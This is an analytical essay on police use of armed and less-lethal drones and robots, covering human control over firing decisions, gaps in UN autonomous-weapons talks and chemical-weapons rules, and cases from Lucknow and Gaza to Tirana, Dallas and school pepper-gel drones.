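Suppose one operator supervises five drones above a crowd of striking workers. Every ten seconds, the software on each drone proposes a person to hit with pepper balls, and the drone fires only if the operator presses a key. Because every shot needs a human action, this is not strictly an autonomous weapon. But five drones produce thirty proposals a minute, which leaves the operator two seconds for each. In that time he has to find the person on the screen, see what that person is doing, notice who is behind them and decide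 whether force is necessary. He will soon be pressing the key out of habit. If an investigator later asks why he fired at a particular striker, he will have no reason to give except that the software proposed him as a target.

Suppose the system instead proposed only one shot a minute across all five drones, and each time showed the operator the previous half-minute of video and a wide view of the people nearby. If he could also refuse without criticism, he could answer for every shot. The delay between approval and firing would still have to be short, because a man who was holding a stone when the operator approved the shot might have dropped it by the time the balls arrived.

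If the drones were changed to fire unless the operator objected within five seconds, they would be autonomous weapons, because they would need no human action to shoot. The manufacturer could still advertise human oversight, since a person would be watching and could stop the shot. But a failure to object would count as consent, even if the operator was looking at another screen.

### Why the arms talks leave the police out

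States discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch says the debate has focused mostly on the laws of war because of this choice of forum. Even a violent protest is not an armed conflict, so a police drone falls outside that debate regardless of what it does.

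Heyns tried to widen the debate over autonomous weapons to include policing. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project, he pointed out at the 2016 talks that using an autonomous weapon to capture someone is still a use of force and needs the same human control. Later that year he told the General Assembly that other UN bodies do not deal with these weapons in domestic policing as they do in war. He wrote that there would be "a clear protection gap" if the Human Rights Council did not take up the subject.

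His objection to "lethal" has in substance succeeded. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the group of government experts that conducts the talks, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The group provisionally agreed that a system still counts if someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects. It also counts if a person sets the target parameters beforehand. Apart from the context of war, a drone that uses software to select strikers and then pepper-sprays them would fit this description quite well.

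But the draft is still tied to war. The description begins with a bracketed phrase that confines it to the Convention's scope, and the prohibitions rest on the law of armed conflict. The talks therefore cover pepper-ball drones only in warfare, where the ban on riot control agents already prohibits armies from fighting with them, and not in policing, where officers may use irritants.

Some of the draft's safeguards would suit the police well and would help the operator with five drones. Under the draft, states should limit the duration, area and number of attacks that a system can carry out on its own, and they should counter automation bias, the tendency to trust whatever a machine proposes.

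The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that autonomous weapons built to target people risk spreading to law enforcement, where they would likely be incompatible with human rights law. It asked states to prohibit any such weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The draft did not ban targeting people. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch gave a similar warning about their spread to policing and border control, and the organisation's report concluded that autonomous weapons would be incompatible with peaceful assembly because nobody can program them for every situation, according to Common Dreams, an American news site.

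### The talks after November 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, although Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had thought as late as October 2025 that it might fail to agree. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the result a week later. In the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he describes a requirement of human judgement and control to ensure compliance with international law "applicable in armed conflict". The December draft had referred to international law generally, and to the law of war in particular. If his summary follows the final wording, the report no longer contains the broader reference, which had left a little room for the human rights rules on policing.

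The agreement was also weaker than it sounds. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, and Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restriction. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

Support for a treaty grew during the autumn. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 by the middle of the November review conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the Convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. When the conference ended in the early hours of 21 November, states had agreed to begin drafting an instrument on the use of these weapons, but the United States and others had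 opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the agreement as a significant step, while the news service swissinfo called it a minimal consensus because of that opposition, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Both descriptions are fair. The drafting will take two years, as Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (2026) reports, and there is no agreement that the result will be binding. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it will cover the police.

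The General Assembly would be a more natural place for Heyns's single approach, since its remit includes human rights as well as war. So far, though, it has mostly referred the question back to the talks in Geneva, which have a narrower remit. In December 2023 it asked the Secretary-General for a report, and in 2024 he urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). That deadline is about to pass without one. In 2025, 156 states backed an Assembly resolution on the subject that called on the parties in Geneva to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

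### Tear gas, delivery devices and trade

Different rules apply to a remote-controlled Skunk, and the gap in them is older. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use riot control agents in "types and quantities" that suit law enforcement, but it does not list the devices that may deliver them. In a 2015 Remote Control Project study, Crowley argued that this left governments free to interpret the treaty as they liked.

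Crowley thought that some remote devices could be useful to police if they met the treaty's limits and human rights standards, but that others were intrinsically unsuitable. One of his worries was devices that fire very large numbers of irritant projectiles over a wide area in a short time, because the doses add up. A Skunk with 4,000 pepper balls is an example. A single ball holds little irritant, and it is hard to say where between one ball and 4,000 the quantity becomes unsuitable for policing.

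He asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, to develop a way to decide which devices are prohibited, to strengthen the rules on declaring them, and to investigate worrying cases. He thought states should assess new police weapons nationally, monitor the trade in them and set up an international expert group on less-lethal weapons. Heyns had originally proposed the expert group, which still had not been set up more than a year later.

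The OPCW has not settled the question of devices. In 2021 its members decided that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is not legitimate law enforcement, but the decision concerns knockout agents and does not cover tear gas or pepper irritants. Crowley's fear that irritants would return to the battlefield looks well founded. Ukraine has accused Russia of dropping tear gas grenades from drones, and in November 2024 the OPCW confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained the tear gas CS.

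Export controls go a little further. Since 2014, the European Union's anti-torture rules have required a licence to export fixed or mountable equipment that spreads irritants over a wide area. This could have affected Desert Wolf, which planned to move to Malta, an EU member, and later said it was building the Skunk in Europe. A complete pepper-ball drone leaving Malta might well have needed a licence. The bare aircraft with brackets that the company described to South African officials in November 2015 probably would not have needed one, at least under these rules. Exporters can easily avoid controls that list only finished equipment by leaving final assembly to the customer.

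In 2019, the UN General Assembly began work on common standards for trade in goods that can be used for torture. A group of government experts reported in 2022, and the Special Rapporteur on torture, Alice Edwards, proposed lists of goods to ban or control in 2023, but there is no treaty yet. This work grew out of a long campaign about restraints, electric shock devices and execution equipment, and no public record links it to the Skunk or to Heyns's report.

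### South Africa after Marikana

The civil drone rules that South Africa introduced in 2015 are about air safety, but they would also have restricted the Skunk. They forbid flying drones in formation or as a swarm, which rules out having one operator control several aircraft, as Desert Wolf had advertised. An operator also needs the aviation authority's approval to release anything from a drone or to fly it close to people. The official deciding on an application considers whether the aircraft might fall on someone or hit another aircraft, so approval would not settle whether it is right to shoot pepper at strikers.

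In 2015, the commission of inquiry into the Marikana shootings recommended a panel of experts on crowd policing, to look among other things for ways of controlling crowds without weapons capable of automatic fire. The police minister appointed the panel in 2016. It finished its report in 2018, but the government did not publish it until 2021. The panel concentrated on training, command, accountability and making the police less military, and it wanted automatic rifles kept out of crowd control. Both the panel and Kieser were responding to the 34 deaths at Marikana, but there is no sign that his drone had any part in the panel's creation. Most of the panel's recommendations concern the officers who would face the crowd in person.

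## Armed police drones and robots since 2014 as tests of the argument

The police drones flown over crowds since 2014 have mostly dropped tear gas grenades, which is simpler than aiming the Skunk's four guns. The cases involving single attackers are a well-known killing by robot, a product that was shelved, and drones with pepper gel, which have been in American schools since this autumn. Dropping tear gas on a demonstration bears out several of Heyns's worries, but most of them do not apply when a remote pilot confronts a school gunman.

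As far as is known, a person at a distance decided when to fire in each of these cases, or would have done.

| Case | Target | Force | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucknow, 2015 | Crowd | Less-lethal: pepper spray | Remote | Police bought drones; no reported use by that December |
| Dallas, 2016 | One gunman | Lethal: explosive | Remote | The gunman died |
| Gaza, 2018 | Crowd | Less-lethal: tear gas, alongside live fire | Remote | Repeated use |
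| Axon, 2022 | One attacker | Less-lethal: Taser | Remote | The company paused the plan |
| West Bank, 2022 | Crowd | Less-lethal: tear gas, stun grenades, sponge rounds | Remote trigger, software tracking | The army installed two sites |
| Haryana, 2024 | Crowd | Less-lethal: tear gas | Remote | Use over several days |
| American schools, 2026 | One attacker | Less-lethal: pepper gel | Remote | Installation under way |
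| Tirana, 2026 | Crowd | Less-lethal: tear gas | Remote | Reported use |

### Tear gas from above

Police in the Indian city of Lucknow bought pepper-spraying drones within a year of the Skunk's launch. Their chief, Yashasvi Yadav, told the news agency AFP that officers could "precisely target the mob in winds and congested areas", according to The Peninsula's *Indian police to use pepper-spraying drones on unruly protesters* (2015). This precision applies only to the place targeted, and pepper released above a crowd lands on whoever is standing there, including people who have done nothing.

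AFP reported five drones at about 600,000 rupees each. The Hindu described a ceremony at which the state's chief minister launched three, costing between 300,000 and 1.2 million rupees, one of them with eight cameras. Perhaps only some of the five were on show, or the ceremony included plain camera drones. By December 2015 the Remote Control Project knew of no report that the police had used any of them. A force can evidently buy, test and publicly launch an armed drone without outsiders being able to tell whether it is ever used.

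Other police forces were looking at armed drones before Desert Wolf showed the Skunk. In January 2014 police in the Chinese city of Tonghua tested at least three drones, and Chinese reports described one as a "rescue-cum-attack aircraft" that could deliver smoke bombs and tear gas. In Texas, the Montgomery County sheriff's office bought a small unmanned helicopter in 2011 with a federal homeland security grant, at first for surveillance. In 2012 its chief deputy said the office was considering rubber bullets and tear gas. The Remote Control Project records both cases and reports no injuries from either.

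The first large test of armed drones over crowds was at the Gaza border fence in 2018, where Israeli forces used them to drop tear gas on Palestinian demonstrators. The Israeli company ISPRA had shown a drone attachment of this kind, called Cyclone, at a Paris arms fair in 2015. It carried 12 small munitions containing a total of about 400 grams of an unspecified "pyrotechnic mixture". The company promised that it would be accurate, cause few injuries and keep police at a distance from rioters.

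If tear gas drones replace gunfire, the effect should have been visible in Gaza. A UN commission of inquiry reported in 2019 that Israeli forces killed 183 people with live ammunition at the demonstrations between 30 March and the end of 2018, and wounded 6,106 with it. Bullet fragments, rubber-coated bullets and tear gas canisters injured another 3,098. The commission did not count canisters from drones separately. The drones may have prevented some shootings, which nobody can count. But Israeli forces clearly used them in addition to rifles, an outcome that Kieser's comparison with live ammunition left out.

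Gaza is an imperfect precedent for ordinary policing because Israel held that the demonstrations were part of its armed conflict with Hamas, while the commission judged them mainly by the rules for law enforcement. Israel's position makes the tear gas harder to defend, because the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Israel has signed but never ratified, forbids using tear gas as a method of warfare.

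In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers who were marching from Punjab towards Delhi to demand guaranteed crop prices. The farmers flew kites to tangle the rotors. A district official in Punjab complained that Haryana's drones were crossing the state line and gassing people on the Punjab side. His complaint illustrates Heyns's point about responsibility well, although the difficulty was not the one Heyns had in mind. Haryana's police had clearly sent the drones, but it was much less clear what authority they had over people in Punjab, where officers on foot would have had to stop at the border.

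Both sides reported dozens of injuries in the farmers' protest, but the totals do not separate injuries caused by drones from those caused by the shells and rubber bullets that police fired from the ground. Shubhkaran Singh, a young farmer, died at another crossing on 21 February of a gunshot wound to the head. No drone killed him, but here too police used drones in addition to older weapons.

Drones also change who gets gassed. Police on the ground mostly fire at the front of a crowd, where the people throwing stones tend to be. A drone can reach the back, where people are often shouting, watching or looking for a way out. A commander could use that reach to break up a group attacking someone in the middle of the crowd, which a police line could not do, but could also carelessly gas the exits.

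### Tirana, November 2026

The newest case is from Albania, where protests against Prime Minister Edi Rama, which began over a planned luxury resort on the Adriatic, have continued since May. On 28 November, the country's independence day, thousands of people clashed with police in the capital. The Albanian outlet 24 Orë reported that evening, in *Tymi mbulon sheshin “Skënderbej”, policia hedh gaz lotsjellës nga dronët* (2026), that police had dropped tear gas from drones towards protesters in the main square. Sula (2026) reports in *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation* that this was the first time Albanian police had done so, and that they also used water cannon and ordinary grenades.

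The evidence that Albanian police dropped tear gas from drones is good but incomplete. Oslobođenje's *Sukobi u Tirani na Dan nezavisnosti* (2026) attributed its report of the drones to social media posts, some of which warned that canisters could hit people. A day later, Pressorg24's *В Албании силовики применили дроны для сбрасывания гранат со слезоточивым газом* relied on videos and said there was still no official confirmation. It dated the incident to 29 November, the day of a second demonstration. Reports from the 28th already mention the drones, so either the date is wrong or police flew them on both days.

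Local media counted 61 people hurt. OBCT's *Protests in Albania, Tirana is burning* adds that one protester was in hospital in a critical condition after the two demonstrations, and that people attacked journalists. None of these accounts links an injury to a drone. Protesters had thrown stones, fireworks and petrol bombs, so the police had a reason to use some force against some of them. Whether they had a reason to drop gas on the square depends on who was under the drones, which only the operators' video could show.

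A falling canister is dangerous even when the gas is mild. Dropped from 30 metres, it lands at nearly 90 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. The parachutes that Desert Wolf planned for its grenade-dropping Skunk would have reduced this danger, but the wind could have carried the grenades off target. The European Convention on Human Rights also binds Albania. In a 2013 case against Turkey, brought for a boy whom a tear gas canister had struck in the face, the European Court of Human Rights held that police may not fire canisters directly at people and that states need clear rules on their use. A lawyer for someone hit in Tirana would surely argue that dropping a canister on a crowd is no better than firing one at people.

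Police can maim people without drones. *What to know about the weapons and tactics* (Mcneil and Corbet, 2026), an account of French riot-control methods, reports that in October 2026 a 17-year-old girl lost an eye at a protest in Mulhouse and a boy of the same age lost a hand in Saint-Étienne. Nothing in the Tirana record shows that drones are worse than that, but the record is too thin to show that they are safer. A police force that wanted to claim they are safer would need to log each drop and each injury.

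### One attacker

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson shot dead five police officers during a protest march in Dallas, Texas, and took cover in a college building. After long negotiations and more shooting, police attached about a pound of explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot close to him and detonated the explosive. It was probably the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. A grand jury declined to charge the officers in 2018.

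Heyns's doubts about distant judgement barely apply here, because police knew who they were facing and what he had done, and had talked to him for a long time. It is also hard to argue that using a robot violated Johnson's dignity when a police sniper could lawfully have shot him. It is less clear why the force had to be lethal once no officer needed to approach him. David Brown, the police chief, said that the other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger. That supports sending a robot, but only indirectly supports putting explosive on it.

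A milder payload was already on the market. Seven months earlier, the Remote Control Project had described a smoke generator that the American company MSI Delivery Systems developed for the Andros series of robots at the request of Remotec, their manufacturer. The Dallas robot was an Andros. Buyers could add pepper or tear gas to the smoke, and an operator could control the device from up to four miles away. The study found no public record of a buyer. Irritant smoke might also have failed against a determined man with a rifle, or driven him out shooting. Still, distance gave the Dallas police time, and police who have time have a stronger duty to try other means before they kill.

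In June 2022, nine days after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the chief executive of Taser maker Axon, Rick Smith, announced a plan for less-lethal drones in schools. The small drones would carry Tasers, and remote operators would fly them, with a person making every decision to fire. A few weeks earlier, Axon's ethics board had voted eight to four against even a limited trial of a Taser drone with police. Nine of the board's members resigned over the plan, and Axon paused the project within days of announcing it.

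The members who left objected to the plan's constant camera surveillance of schools and thought the drone had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. They also feared that armed drones would spread to other police work, above all in neighbourhoods where police already use a lot of force. A critic could accept a remote operator using a Taser on a gunman and still oppose the product for these reasons.

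Another company, Mithril Defense of Austin, Texas, has now installed something similar. It keeps drones inside schools and flies them from its headquarters, at up to 50 miles an hour down the corridors, according to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters*. Schools in Colorado, Florida and Georgia were the first to sign up. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (2026) counted at least nine such schools in July and said the drones were meant to distract a gunman until police arrive. At Deltona High School in Florida, the pilots have sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and the company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds, according to Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026).

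Fifteen seconds is a goal, and the flying is the easy part. At 50 miles an hour a drone covers about 335 metres in that time, more than the length of most schools, though corners and doors would slow it down. The delay will come from noticing the attack, locating the gunman and deciding to act.

### The hardest case for Heyns

Suppose a man with a rifle is walking through such a school, with no officer in the building and the nearest patrol car five minutes away. Pepper gel from a drone may be the mildest force that could stop him, so every premise about minimum force supports using it. The pilot has one person to judge, and what he is doing is clear. As Heyns said of unmanned weapons generally, the drone cannot arrest the man or bandage his victims, but nobody else is there to do so either.

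Kieser's argument about fear is also strongest here, because a pilot in Austin has nothing to fear from a gunman in a school. At Uvalde, nearly 400 officers came to the school, but 77 minutes passed before any of them confronted the gunman. Poor command had a lot to do with the delay, and so did the officers' knowledge that he had a powerful rifle.

Mistakes would do less harm too. In 2021, in Arvada, Colorado, a bystander named Johnny Hurley shot a man who had just killed a police officer, then picked up the man's rifle. Another officer mistook Hurley for the attacker and shot him dead. A drone pilot could easily make the same mistake, but Hurley would have survived being sprayed with pepper gel.

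The case for the drones is strong in an emergency but much weaker in an ordinary school week. The United States has well over 100,000 schools. Even if ten of them were attacked every year, an average school would have an attack about once in 10,000 years. Almost every alarm a pilot answers will therefore be false, caused by a slammed locker, a prank call or a toy gun, and his main skill must be recognising that there is no attacker. A pilot who has trained for months to reach someone in 15 seconds may not be good at that. A head teacher who has paid for the drones may also want them to help with fights in corridors.

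A strict rule could deal with most of this by allowing pepper gel only against a person who is shooting or plainly about to shoot, requiring the pilot to describe that person aloud before firing, and ensuring that the company isn't the only one holding the recording. The last requirement matters because the pilots work for Mithril. Heyns worried about blurred responsibility, and here a private employee in one state may use force on a pupil in another, on behalf of a school, before the police know about the incident.

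The same machine over a demonstration would be much harder to justify. A crowd has no single attacker whom police could stop to end the danger, and most of the people in it have a right to be there. Police are normally already present, so they don't need a drone to act before they arrive. A gunman who isn't sprayed goes on killing, but police can often wait, talk or let people go home instead of gassing a crowd. Since the drone is remotely controlled in both situations, remote control cannot explain why one use is acceptable and the other is not. The difference is whether the operator can identify the person he is about to hurt and explain why he must do it now.

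### American rules stop at lethal weapons

North Dakota passed the earliest of the American rules in April 2015, before most of these cases. The bill's sponsor, Rick Becker, wanted to ban all weapons on police drones. After lobbying by a police association, legislators narrowed the ban to lethal weapons, so police could still fit drones with Tasers, pepper spray or rubber bullets. The law requires a warrant for most drone surveillance in criminal investigations, but not for pepper-spraying a crowd from a drone.

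Californian police need approval from elected officials for their military-style equipment. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eight to three to let police kill with robots when lives were in imminent danger and no other force would be enough. The police had no armed robots but wanted the option of attaching explosives to robots, much as police had done in Dallas. After a week of protests, the supervisors banned lethal force by robots for the time being and sent the question back to committee. The reversal left less-lethal robots largely unaffected.

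Federal law adds few restrictions. Since 2018 it has prohibited flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached without the Federal Aviation Administration's permission, but it defines a dangerous weapon as one that can readily cause death or serious injury. Pepper gel probably does not meet that definition, and the agency does not regulate flights inside buildings.

These rules forbid police from using robots to kill, which they have rarely done, but still allow the more common use of robots for less-lethal force. Voters naturally care most about being killed by a robot, but North Dakota's amendment limited the state's ban to lethal weapons, which left police free to arm drones with less-lethal ones.

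### When software does the aiming

None of the police weapons described here selects its own targets. The weapon that comes closest is military. In November 2022 the Associated Press reported that Israel had installed robotic guns at two sites in the West Bank, above the al-Aroub refugee camp and at a checkpoint in Hebron. The guns can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, and their software tracks targets. A soldier still has to choose the target and press the trigger, so the guns are remote-controlled rather than autonomous. Residents of the camp said the guns had fired tear gas at young protesters.

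Those guns remove a practical limit on remote force. An operator who aims by hand through a camera can target only so many people a minute, and he has to look at each of them to aim. When software keeps the sight on a moving person, he can fire faster and look less. The maker argues that better aim means fewer bystanders are hit, which is probably true of sponge bullets, but tear gas spreads to everyone nearby however well the gun is aimed.

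Devices that need no operator are older and cruder. The Intercept singled out a German machine that releases tear gas when it detects a likely robbery. Like the German system on Heyns's list, it does little to select its targets. A police force could install one in an evidence room without any public debate, and outsiders might learn of it only after it gassed someone by mistake.
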